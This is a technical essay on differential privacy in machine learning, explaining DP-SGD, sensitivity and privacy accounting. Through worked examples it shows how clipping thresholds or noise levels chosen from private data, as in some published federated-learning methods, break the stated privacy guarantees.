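# Data-dependent gradient preprocessing and the validity of differential privacy guarantees

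## What does differential privacy promise, and how does private training deliver it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016; revised from a 2006 conference paper) gave the definition and the basic method for meeting it. The method is to work out how much one person's data could change the answer, then add random noise on that scale. The US Census Bureau adopted a variant early on for a public mapping tool. Technology companies now apply the idea to machine learning, where the answer is a trained model, such as Google's recent language model VaultGemma.

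Training data needs this protection because models can memorise it. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites a large body of work in which researchers recovered exact copies of training data from production language models just by querying them.

Models are usually trained privately with DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. DP-SGD caps how much each training record can add to a model update, then adds noise in proportion to the cap. A proof derives a numerical privacy guarantee from the cap and the noise. The proof has conditions, and a programmer can break one by using the same private records to set the cap or decide how else to process the gradients. The mistake is hard to notice because the training software still reports the same number.

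### The definition

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain the promise with the example of a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, his insurer learns of it, and his premiums rise. The study may have harmed him, but it would have harmed him just as much if he had not taken part. Differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the guarantee covers only the difference that his own record makes.

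To make this exact, call any randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and produces an output a *mechanism*, and call two datasets *neighbouring* if they differ in one record. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, however unlikely those datasets are. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 means that adding or removing one record makes no outcome more than about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, an outcome can become up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8, nearly 3,000 times.

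The δ term allows for rare failures, and it has to be small. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, whose version of DP-SGD became the standard one, prefer a δ below 1/n for a dataset of n records (*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, 2016). The reason is that a mechanism could publish each record in full with probability δ and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0. At δ = 1/n, it would expose one person per run on average. Dwork and colleagues discuss a mechanism of this kind and find its "lottery" philosophy unpalatable.

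### Two ways to differ by one record

The word "differ" has two common readings. Under *add/remove*, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under *replace-one*, the datasets have the same size, but one record in the first is replaced by another in the second. A record is often a single training example, but it can also be everything one user contributed, which gives a stronger guarantee known as user-level privacy.

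Add/remove privacy protects the number of records as well as their contents, as *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) points out, while replace-one privacy protects only the contents. For example, a mechanism that outputs the exact number of records satisfies replace-one privacy with ε = 0, because neighbouring datasets always have the same size. The same mechanism fails to satisfy add/remove privacy for every ε and any δ below 1.

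An add/remove guarantee can be converted to a replace-one guarantee. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a replace-one guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). For example, an add/remove guarantee with ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵ implies a replace-one guarantee with ε = 2.52 and δ of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Most libraries, including Meta's Opacus, do their accounting under add/remove. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks that guess which of two records was used to train a model. The attacks extracted more information than the add/remove figure would allow, but no more than the replace-one figure allowed. Someone who wants to hide a patient's diagnosis when the patient is known to be in the data therefore needs the replace-one figure.

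### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

Suppose the mechanism should release some numerical function f of the data, such as a count or a sum of vectors. The *global sensitivity* of f is the largest change that one record can cause, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖.

Here ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. A count has sensitivity 1 under add/remove. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity at all, since the next record might belong to a billionaire, but if the analyst first caps each income at $100,000 the sensitivity is $100,000. Dwork and colleagues stress that this quantity belongs to the function and is "independent of the database". (The *local* sensitivity, the largest change from the dataset actually held, can be far smaller and is not a safe replacement.)

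The *Gaussian mechanism* releases f(D) plus a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σΔ in every coordinate. Its privacy depends only on σ, the *noise multiplier*, because dividing everything by Δ puts the worst pair of neighbours exactly one unit apart. An observer then has to tell a draw from N(0, σ²) from a draw from N(1, σ²). One textbook bound, which Abadi and colleagues quote, makes a single release (ε, δ)-private whenever ε < 1 and δ ≥ 0.8 · exp(−(σε)²/2). With σ = 5 and ε = 0.9, the smallest δ this bound allows is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

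All of this assumes that Δ is a true bound. If the real change can be ten times the Δ in the code, the two bell curves can be ten units apart instead of one, and the effective noise multiplier is a tenth of the nominal one.

Two general rules let programmers build large algorithms out of such releases. *Post-processing* means that computation on a private output causes no further privacy loss, as long as it does not use the private data again. For example, an agency may round a noisy count to the nearest ten without increasing ε. *Adaptive composition* means that privacy losses add up even when someone chooses each release based on earlier private outputs. If an analyst sees a noisy histogram with ε = 0.5, and then asks for a finer breakdown of its fullest bin at another 0.5, the total privacy loss is at most 1. Both rules apply to earlier outputs that already include noise, and neither covers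 a choice that someone makes by looking at the raw records.

### One step of DP-SGD

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The gradient of the loss on one record is a vector that gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, so the algorithm steps in the opposite direction. At step t, DP-SGD in the form Abadi and colleagues analysed does the following.

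1. **Sample a batch.** Each of the N records enters the batch independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size. This is Poisson sampling, and the actual batch size varies from step to step.
2. **Compute a gradient for each record**, gᵢ, always at the same current parameters θₜ.
3. **Clip.** Replace each gᵢ by gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where C is the clipping threshold. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient shorter than C stays as it is.
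4. **Sum** the clipped gradients.
5. **Add noise** Z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I), that is, independent noise of standard deviation σC on every coordinate.
6. **Update** the model: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/L) · (sum + Z), where η is the learning rate.

The division by L in the last line is post-processing, because L is fixed in advance. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing by a quantity that varies with the data needs a separate analysis.

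Abadi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with an expected batch size of 600 and a threshold of 4 for each layer of the network. At a noise multiplier of 4, the noise on each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of 16, or about 0.027 after division by 600. Their private models reached 95% accuracy at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, both with δ = 10⁻⁵. A similar network trained without privacy reached 98.3%.

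DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before combining the gradients. Clipping is also common in ordinary training, but programmers usually clip the average gradient of the batch. That would do little for privacy, because one very large gradient could still determine the direction of the average, and clipping would only reduce the average's length.

### Why one record moves the sum by at most C

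Let D′ be D with one extra record z, and suppose that the same random choices select the same batch B from the records the two datasets share. If the sampling leaves z out, the two sums are identical. If it picks z, then

sum(D′) − sum(D) = [Σ_B clip(gᵢ) + clip(g_z)] − Σ_B clip(gᵢ) = clip(g_z),

‖sum(D′) − sum(D)‖ = ‖clip(g_z)‖ ≤ C.

So the sum has global sensitivity C, and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC gives exactly the Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ. This argument works only if C is the same for D and D′, because the first line assumes that every shared record contributes the same vector to both sums. If adding z changes C, the clipped gradients of the other records may also change, and then their terms no longer cancel.

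The gradients in a batch must also be computed independently of one another. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) note in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that if one record's gradient influences the computation of the next, changing that record alters both gradients, and clipping each one separately does not restore the bound. The algorithm therefore computes every gradient in a batch at the same θₜ.

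Other set-ups change the constant. Under replace-one, the sum can move by 2C, because the old and new records' gradients may both have length C and point in opposite directions. The same is true of fixed-size batches, because a record that enters must replace another.

The condition on C allows it to change during training. If a programmer sets a schedule of thresholds beforehand, the proof holds at each step with that step's value. But a good schedule is hard to guess. Too low a threshold discards information about the size of the gradients, and too high a threshold adds more noise than training can tolerate, since the noise grows in proportion to C. The right range also differs widely between tasks. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed thresholds between 0.22 and 0.95 on one task, and between 16 and 135 on another.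 An obvious shortcut is to choose C by looking at the gradients. Abadi and colleagues recommend the median length of the unclipped gradients as a good value in practice, but that median depends on the private data.

### What the privacy accountant takes as input

A full training run repeats the step thousands of times. Each step computes gradients using the model that earlier steps produced, but those steps affect the model only through noisy updates, so adaptive composition applies. Adding up the privacy losses from every step would give a total too large to be useful. Programmers therefore use a *privacy accountant*, software that computes a tighter bound on the total loss. The bound also takes sampling into account, since a record cannot leak through a batch that doesn't include it.

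The accountant computes ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and a target δ. For σ = 4, q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, whereas the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34. Increasing T to 40,000 roughly doubles the accountant's ε, to 2.55.

The accountant does not take the clipping threshold C as an input. As Andrew and colleagues note, the sampling rate and the noise multiplier fully specify the privacy loss of one round, because the noise scales with C and the threshold cancels out. The accountant also does not receive the gradients or the code that clips them. Its ε is correct if no record can move the sum by more than C, but this condition cannot be checked from the accountant's inputs.

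### The adversary behind the guarantee

Researchers often restate the definition as a game. In Wang and colleagues' version, the adversary receives both neighbouring datasets, the sampling rate and the noise scale. A challenger secretly picks one dataset, runs one step of DP-SGD on it and gives the result to the adversary, who must say which dataset was used. Abadi and colleagues also allow the adversary to know the whole training procedure and to control some or all of the other records. Composition extends the game to the whole training run, so the adversary may see every noisy update. An outsider who sees only the finished model has a post-processed version of those updates, and so can't distinguish the datasets any better than this adversary can.

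The random noise and the choice of records in each batch stay hidden from the adversary. Van Dijk and Nguyen also treat the exact batch size as hidden, because revealing it would lose the factor of two that Poisson sampling saves.

The guarantee then limits the adversary's success. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the bound as TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, where TPR is how often the adversary says the record was present when it was, and FPR is how often it says so when the record was absent. At ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an adversary with an FPR of 1% can detect a record that is present at most 3.5% of the time.

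Differential privacy must hold even against an adversary who has both datasets and the training code. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption keeps the guarantee valid whatever side information turns up later. For any given batch, such an adversary can work out which threshold the code would choose with the record and without it. Nobody can therefore defend a flawed step by arguing that an outsider would not know the other people's gradients.

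## Why must a sensitivity bound hold for every possible dataset?

An analyst who scales noise to global sensitivity must add enough for every possible dataset, even though she holds only one. Suppose she wants to release the median of 101 incomes, each between $0 and $1 million. In increasing order, the 50th, 51st and 52nd incomes are $41,000, $41,200 and $41,300. The median is the 51st, so replacing one record can move it by at most $200. Yet the median's global sensitivity is $1 million, because in another possible dataset 51 people earn nothing and 50 earn $1 million, and changing one of the zeros to $1 million moves the median from $0 to $1 million. Noise on that scale would make the answer useless, so why can't she scale the noise to the data she has?

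The $200 in this example is the median's *local sensitivity*. For a function f and a dataset D, it is

LS(D) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all D′ that neighbour D.

Local sensitivity, LS(D), is calculated with D fixed and only the neighbour varying. Global sensitivity is the largest value of LS(D) over all datasets. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011, the full version of a 2007 conference paper) introduced local sensitivity to private data analysis. It also showed that adding noise in proportion to local sensitivity does not protect privacy, because the amount of noise reveals something about the data.

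### The median counterexample

In their example, the mechanism also releases a median, here of a dataset D of 101 values that are each either 0 or some large number Λ. Neighboring datasets differ by the replacement of one value. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ · LS(D), where LS(D) is the local sensitivity of the median at D.

Let D contain 52 zeros and 49 Λs. The 51st value is 0, so the median is 0. Replacing a zero with Λ leaves 51 zeros, so the median is still 0. No other single replacement changes the median, so the local sensitivity is 0. The mechanism therefore adds no noise and always outputs 0.

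Let D′ contain 51 zeros and 50 Λs. It differs from D in one record, and its median is also 0. But replacing one more zero with Λ would leave 50 zeros and move the median to Λ. The local sensitivity is therefore Λ, and the mechanism adds noise with standard deviation σΛ. Since the noise is continuous, the mechanism outputs exactly 0 with probability zero.

Now let S be the set of all outputs other than 0, and put it into the definition:

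Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No value of ε helps, because the factor e^ε multiplies a probability of zero. The inequality holds only if δ is 1, which gives no protection. An observer can tell from a single output which dataset the mechanism used. The two medians are equal, so this information comes entirely from the noise.

Rounding the output barely changes the result. With Λ = 100 and σ = 5, the noise on D′ has a standard deviation of 500, and the output rounds to 0 in fewer than one run in a thousand, so δ would still have to exceed 0.999.

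The problem can occur even when both datasets receive some noise. Suppose D has 50 zeros, two 1s and 49 values of 101. Its median and local sensitivity are both 1. Replacing one zero with 101 leaves the median at 1 but raises the local sensitivity to 100. With σ = 5, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 5 to 500. The probability of an output more than 25 away from 1 is then less than one in a million on the first dataset and about 96% on the second. At a δ of 3 × 10⁻⁵, ε must therefore be at least 14, compared with 0.9 for the same σ when the noise is scaled to the true sensitivity.

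### Why distant datasets matter

The analyst's incomes may be nowhere near such a boundary, but she knows this only because she has looked at the private data, and her rule for choosing the noise must also cover other datasets.

Replacing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other. If the rule adds little noise for the first dataset and a lot for the last, the noise must grow somewhere in between. If it jumps in a single replacement, the datasets before and after are neighbours, and the person whose record differs between them has no protection. Everyone else's records affect which side of the jump that person's dataset falls on, so nobody could promise protection before collecting the data.

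Nissim and colleagues conclude that the noise magnitude "has to be an insensitive function" of the data. A constant noise level based on global sensitivity meets this requirement. Two other methods allow less noise on favourable data. Smooth sensitivity limits how fast the noise level can change as the data changes, and propose-test-release runs a private test first.

### Smaller losses under an unchanged mechanism

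A better version of the objection is that the analyst can leave the mechanism and its noise alone and calculate how much privacy a particular record loses. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) formalized this by fixing both the dataset and the record. The per-instance loss is the smallest ε for which the differential privacy inequality holds, in both directions, between that dataset and the same dataset with the record added or removed. With the ordinary ε, the inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets.

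A record's privacy loss can be much smaller than the worst case. Many privacy accountants use the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two output distributions are, because it can be added across training steps. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) calculate that, for a sum over the whole dataset with Gaussian noise, a record's divergence is proportional to the square of the length of its contribution. If a record's gradient has length C/10, its divergence at that step is a hundredth of the value used by a worst-case accountant, which assumes length C.

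Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied this kind of calculation to real training runs. Their software measures the length of each record's gradient, caps it at C, computes that record's divergence at each step and adds up the results. Measuring every gradient at every step would be too slow, so they updated the lengths three times per pass through the data. For 1,000 randomly chosen records, the correlation between such estimates and the exact values was above 0.99.

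On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, individual ε ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the records reached the worst-case ε. On the easier MNIST digits, only about 3% reached it, and the median ε was 0.43. Yu and colleagues suggest that on an easy task the loss falls quickly and the gradients shrink with it.

In their MNIST runs, they took the shortcut described earlier by setting the clipping threshold to the median gradient length at the start of training, and they acknowledge that they did not count the resulting privacy loss. The CIFAR-10 runs don't have this problem because they used a fixed threshold of 1.

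Thudi and colleagues' *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) goes further by taking the rest of the dataset into account. It examines how much updates differ between random batches drawn with and without a given record. If most of these updates are closer together than the clipping threshold would allow, the record has a smaller per-instance privacy loss. The analysis also adds up privacy losses over training using a kind of expected loss at each step, rather than the largest possible loss used in the standard analysis. Many MNIST and CIFAR-10 records leak far less than the worst-case bound allows.

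This is good evidence that DP-SGD often protects ordinary records better than its reported ε suggests. It also helps explain why attacks on trained models often recover less than the bound permits. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points to other reasons: losses in converting between privacy definitions, and attackers who see only the final model or can only query it. A weak attack result therefore does not show that the data are favourable.

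### Why this does not justify less noise

Both analyses study unmodified DP-SGD. Yu and colleagues note that their accounting does not alter the update rule, so the worst-case guarantee is unchanged. The noise still covers a gradient of length C, whether or not such a gradient occurs.

If a company cut the noise because its median record had an ε of 0.43, the records already at the worst case would lose protection, and those records are not a random selection. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, had an average ε 44% higher than automobiles, the class with the highest. When they classified faces by gender, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35% higher than the group with the highest.

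The company would also have chosen its noise by looking at private data, which is the mistake in the median example. *Gradients Look Alike* similarly notes that an audit does no harm if it stays inside the organisation, but can leak private information if it is used to change the training or decide whether to release the model. The company can choose a smaller noise multiplier without consulting the data, as long as it reports the larger worst-case ε that results.

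Feldman and Zrnic write that an individual bound does not by itself imply any formal guarantee, because it depends on the sensitive value of the record. But they also show how to build a real guarantee from such bounds with a *privacy filter*. The analyst sets one fixed privacy budget for every record. Before each step, the software calculates how much privacy loss the step would add for each record, and it leaves out any record whose total would exceed the budget.

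Suppose a platform publishes 1,000 noisy daily counts of users who took part in some activity. Ordinary accounting calculates each user's privacy loss as if they appeared in all 1,000 counts, even though most users appear in only a few. A filter could include each user in up to ten counts and omit that user from later ones. The privacy guarantee then holds however many counts the platform publishes, but the counts become too low once the filter has dropped many active users.

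The filter works because it decides whether to keep a record using only that record's data and earlier noisy outputs. Given the same earlier outputs, it keeps the same records from two neighbouring datasets, apart from the one that differs. The other records' contributions therefore cancel, as they do in the proof for DP-SGD with a fixed threshold. The published budget is a constant, so it reveals nothing about the data.

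### The leak in publishing a data-dependent ε

An individual ε is not a constant, and publishing it can undo the protection it measures. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, give an example with a simple count. The mechanism releases o = Q + noise, where Q is the true count and the noise has standard deviation σ. An attacker knows that she is not in the data, and that her record would raise the count by 1. The data holder tells her the privacy loss she would face from this particular output, which is

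ε = |2o − 2Q − 1| / (2σ²).

She knows everything in this equation except Q. Solving it gives Q = o − 0.5 ± σ²ε.

Suppose the true count is 37, σ is 5 and the output is 40.3. Her loss is then only 5.6/50 = 0.112. The equation gives her two candidates, 42.6 and 37, and because a count must be a whole number, she recovers the protected value exactly. Redberg and Wang show that this recovery succeeds with probability 1.

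A summary over the whole dataset can also leak information. Suppose a company publishes the largest individual ε for a training run, which is 7.8 with one unusual record and 2.1 without it. An adversary who holds both datasets and the noisy models can calculate both values and tell from the published one whether the record was included.

Yu and colleagues propose telling each person only their own ε. This ε depends only on the person's own record and the sequence of noisy models, which training has already protected, so it is post-processing with respect to everyone else's data. The disclosure in the counting example failed because it gave Redberg and Wang's attacker a number calculated from the true count, and so from other people's raw data.

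Another option is to add noise to the statistics. Yu and colleagues released averages and quantiles of the individual privacy losses this way, with an additional privacy loss of ε = 0.1. On MNIST, the noise changed the average from 0.686 to 0.681 and the median from 0.431 to 0.436. Redberg and Wang instead publish a privately computed function that anyone can apply to their own data to get a bound on their privacy loss.

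Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with a different training method in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. In PATE, many "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the private data, vote on labels for a "student" model, and the mechanism adds noise to the votes. When the teachers agree strongly, one record can hardly affect the winning label, so the actual privacy loss is much lower than the worst-case bound. But that loss depends on the votes and has a large global sensitivity, so Papernot and colleagues used smooth sensitivity to add noise to it before publishing it. This added less than 50% to the raw estimate.

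## What breaks when the clipping threshold is computed from the batch?

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data. Each client sends a server only its *update*, the change that its data would make to the model. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) adapted DP-SGD to this setting, treating each client's whole dataset as one record. In each round, the server clips the clients' updates, sums them, adds Gaussian noise and sends out the new model. It sets the clipping threshold to the median length of the updates received in that round, and scales the noise to that median.

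Geyer and colleagues acknowledge that computing the median without noise is, "strictly speaking", a violation of privacy, but they judge the leak to be small and leave a private version to future work. They give no estimate of the leak, and their privacy accounting leaves it out, so the ε of 8 they report covers only the noisy sum. People who find the code without the paper may miss this caveat, and the code's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists "No issues known".

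They credit the rule to Abadi and colleagues. But that paper recommends the median in a single sentence, "over the course of training", which sounds like a way to pick one value for a whole run, and its experiments kept C constant. Abadi and colleagues do not account for the privacy loss from finding the median, although they do for another data-dependent step, a noisy principal component analysis of the inputs.

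Other researchers have followed the advice more cautiously. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022), the researchers could not look at the hospitals' raw gradients, so they fixed C at the median from a brief training run on a separate set of chest X-rays, and no private record influenced it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also uses a fixed C, taken from a few passes of non-private training. If such a run uses the private records, the choice of C can leak information about them, but C does not change with each batch. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does recompute the median every round, but it uses updates that clients built from already noisy gradients and applies the result in the next round. The median is post-processing if the noise makes those gradients private.

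Geyer and colleagues' method computes the median from the raw updates and uses it to clip those same updates. This leaks information in two separate ways, through the clipped sum and through the noise.

### One record can rescale all the others

Suppose a round has 101 updates that all point in the same direction, 50 of length 1 and 51 of length 10. The 51st shortest update has length 10, so the server clips at 10 and leaves every update unchanged. The sum is 50 × 1 + 51 × 10 = 560.

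Removing one client with a long update leaves 50 short updates and 50 long ones. With an even number of values, PyTorch's median function returns the lower of the two middle ones, so the threshold drops to 1. Every update then has length 1 after clipping, and the sum is 100.

The sum has changed by 460, but the privacy proof relies on one record changing it by at most 10. The departing client accounts for 10 of the 460, and the other 450 comes from the 50 remaining long updates, each of which shrinks from 10 to 1.

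Breaking the tie differently does not solve the problem. If the software averages the two middle values, the threshold is 5.5, the sum is 325 and the change is 235. If the client swaps its long update for a short one instead of leaving, there is no tie. Then 51 of the 101 updates are short, so the threshold is 1 and the sum is 101. This replace-one version is closer to Geyer and colleagues' system, in which the server chooses a fixed number of clients for each round.

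With a noise multiplier of 5, a single release should satisfy ε = 0.9 at a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the original example, the output along the shared direction centres on 560 with the client and 100 without, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 with the client and 5 without. An observer who guesses that the client took part whenever the output exceeds 150 would be wrong in fewer than one run in a trillion. The true ε at the same δ is at least 53.

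If the long updates have length R instead of 10, the sum changes by 51R − 50, which approaches 51 times the threshold as R grows. The noise then has to mask a change roughly as large as removing half the round's participants would cause.

Real updates do not all point in the same direction, but even if all 101 were mutually perpendicular, removing the client would change the sum by √(50 × 9² + 10²), or about 64, more than six times the assumed bound.

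### The noise gives away the threshold

The noise has standard deviation σC, so its level reveals C, just as it revealed the local sensitivity in the median example. A small change in C would be hard to detect from a single noisy number, but a model update contains a separate draw of noise for every parameter, which makes the change easier to detect.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well an observer can tell two distributions apart. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how much more likely the output is under the first than under the second. In other words, it is the average privacy loss. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s with the record and s′ without it, and ignore any change in the sum. For one coordinate,

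KL = ln(s′/s) + s²/(2s′²) − 1/2.

Write s = (1 + η)s′, so that η is the fractional change in the noise. Then

KL = ½ · [(1 + η)² − 1 − 2 ln(1 + η)].

For small η, ln(1 + η) is close to η − η²/2. The terms in η cancel, the bracket comes to about 2η², and the divergence is about η². The noise on different coordinates is independent, so their divergences add up. For d coordinates,

KL ≈ dη².

In a single update with a million parameters, a 1% change in the threshold gives a divergence of about 100, and a 0.1% change gives about 1. The Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ has a divergence of 1/(2σ²), which is about 0.03 at σ = 4. By this measure, a 0.1% change in the threshold leaks about as much as 32 correct releases.

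The noise multiplier σ does not appear in dη². Raising it increases both noise levels by the same factor, so the ratio the observer measures stays the same and the leak is not reduced.

An attack would be simple, because the adversary in the definition knows everyone's data and can subtract the expected sum from the output, leaving only the noise. With a million draws, she can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 0.07%. A 1% change in the standard deviation is 14 times that error, so she would almost always detect it. A 0.1% change is only 1.4 times the error, so it would improve her guess but not make her certain.

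### Clipping at the maximum, or dividing by the threshold

A programmer might try to avoid the rescaling by setting the threshold to the largest gradient length in the batch. Clipping then changes no gradients, so removing one record doesn't affect what the others contribute. But the amount of noise still reveals whether the record was present, because it is proportional to the threshold. In a batch with 100 gradients of length 1 and one of length 10, the threshold is 10 and the noise has standard deviation 10σ. Without the long gradient, these fall to 1 and σ. Whichever dataset the server used, the average privacy loss is at least 1.8 per parameter, or 1,800 for a model with a thousand parameters.

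Dividing the clipped sum by the threshold and then adding noise with a fixed standard deviation σ does not solve the rescaling problem. Each record then contributes a vector of length at most 1, and the noise level does not depend on the data, but removing one client can still change the threshold and rescale the other contributions. In the example with 101 updates, the divided sum is 560/10 = 56 with the client and 100/1 = 100 without, a change of 44 where the proof assumes at most 1. This time the short updates cause the jump, because their contributions rise from 0.1 to 1.

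If the programmer then multiplies the noisy result by C to restore its original scale, the noise again has standard deviation σC. This multiplication is not post-processing, because C comes from the raw data. The procedure is algebraically equivalent to the ordinary median rule and has both of its leaks.

### Conditioning on the threshold

Some privacy proofs treat the threshold as already known. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) have each client set a threshold for every layer of the model. The threshold is the median L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates) of that layer's gradients over the client's own records. The client clips the gradients to this threshold and adds Laplace noise. Wei and colleagues argue that, "conditioned on" the threshold, this is the standard Laplace mechanism and has the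 standard guarantee.

Conditioning on the threshold compares two neighbouring datasets as if they had the same threshold. This would be valid if the threshold were an earlier private output with its own privacy loss. But Wei and colleagues compute it as a median from raw gradients, and that median will usually differ between neighbouring datasets.

Their guarantee has no δ, so even a tiny difference breaks it. If the noise has scale b for one dataset and a larger scale b′ for the other, the ratio of the two densities at x is

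(b/b′) · exp(|x| · (1/b − 1/b′)).

This grows without limit as x moves away from zero, so no finite ε can bound it. A δ term could allow for the most revealing outputs, which are very rare when b and b′ are close, but a claim with δ = 0 fails.

Wei and colleagues report that their method reaches a target accuracy at ε of about 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a fixed threshold, and they describe this as stronger privacy. But their method does not satisfy the ε used in the comparison. The results do suggest that adapting the threshold helps accuracy. The labels in their test data were exactly x₁ + x₂ + 1, so the gradients could shrink towards zero as the model learned the formula. The threshold and the noise could then shrink too. A threshold that tracked the gradients privately should offer much of the same benefit.

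The problem can also arise when a theoretical result is implemented in code. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) proves how fast training converges when C is an exact quantile of the gradient lengths and the noise scales with C. The quantile is taken over the distribution that generates the data, so if that distribution describes a wider population, no individual training record affects C. The paper acknowledges that real systems may have only an approximation of this quantile. If a programmer uses the current batch's quantile instead, the threshold again depends on the private records.

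### When the leak is small

Geyer and colleagues may well be right about ordinary data. The 101 updates in the example have a wide gap in the middle, exactly where removing one update moves the median. If a round instead has m updates with lengths spread evenly between 0.5C and 1.5C, the median is C and neighbouring lengths are about C/m apart. Removing one client with a long update then lowers the median by half a gap, so the threshold falls by C/(2m), a fraction η = 1/(2m).

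The rescaling is now modest, with about m/2 other updates shrinking by C/(2m) each. If they all point the same way, this adds C/4 to the change in the sum. One client can therefore move the sum by 1.25C instead of C, which is equivalent to cutting the noise multiplier by a fifth. Larger rounds do not reduce this effect, because the threshold moves less but rescales more updates.

The noise reveals less when more clients take part in a round. Substituting η = 1/(2m) into dη² gives a divergence of d/(4m²). The three experiments that Geyer and colleagues report averaged about 50, 220 and 508 clients per round. For a model with a million parameters, the divergences would be about 100, 5 and 1 per round. For a model with 200,000 parameters, they would be a fifth as large. Geyer and colleagues suggest that several hundred hospitals could train a model together, but a group of that size would have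 rounds towards the small end of this range, where the noise reveals the most.

Random sampling also hides much of a record's influence, both because it leaves the record out of many rounds and because the median varies from one random batch to the next. With 500 updates spread evenly as above, the median varies by about 2% between batches, while removing one record shifts it by 0.1%. An outsider who does not know which records are in the batch could hardly notice such a shift.

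### A dataset that defeats random sampling

The guarantee also has to hold for less convenient datasets. In one such dataset, half of the 60,000 records have gradients of length 1 and half have gradients of length 10. We then add one record whose gradient has length 5. We assume that these lengths stay the same throughout training, as they do when the loss is linear in the model's parameters. Training uses σ = 4, a sampling rate of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, for which Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

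Without the extra record, the median of a batch is 1 or 10, or 5.5 if there is a tie and the software averages the middle values. The median is exactly 5 whenever the batch contains the extra record and equal numbers of short and long gradients. The noise then has a standard deviation of 20, which cannot occur without the record. With a million parameters, an adversary who sees the update can easily distinguish a standard deviation of 20 from the 22 produced by a tie.

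The extra record enters a batch with probability 1%. When it does, the other gradients split evenly about 1.6% of the time. Each step therefore exposes the record with probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so a single step needs a δ of about that size, which is 16 times the δ claimed for the entire run. Over 10,000 steps, the probability that the record is exposed at least once is about 80%.

This dataset is contrived, but an adversary who controls all the other records could build it. That could happen when a company collects training data from the public.

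### Releasing only the final model

That adversary sees every update, whereas a company would normally publish only the finished model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) studies the case where the intermediate models stay secret, and notes that most realistic deployments have no need to reveal them. Geyer and colleagues cannot rely on this secrecy, because they want to protect clients from one another and their server sends the current model to the clients it selects in each round. A client selected twice in a row can subtract one model from the next and recover the noisy update.

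The objection is stronger for a company that trains on its own servers. In the example with 60,000 records, the final model contains the accumulated noise of 10,000 steps, about half with a threshold of 1 and half with a threshold of 10, so a single step with a threshold of 5 would not be noticeable.

But hiding the intermediate models protects much less when the same change happens at every step. Suppose the loss is linear and every record takes part in all T steps. At each step, removing one record changes the threshold by a fraction η and the clipped sum by the same vector, of length Δ. For the noise alone, an observer who sees every update can measure its level T times, for a total divergence of about T · dη². In the final model, the noise from all the steps adds up to one draw per parameter, so the divergence is only dη².

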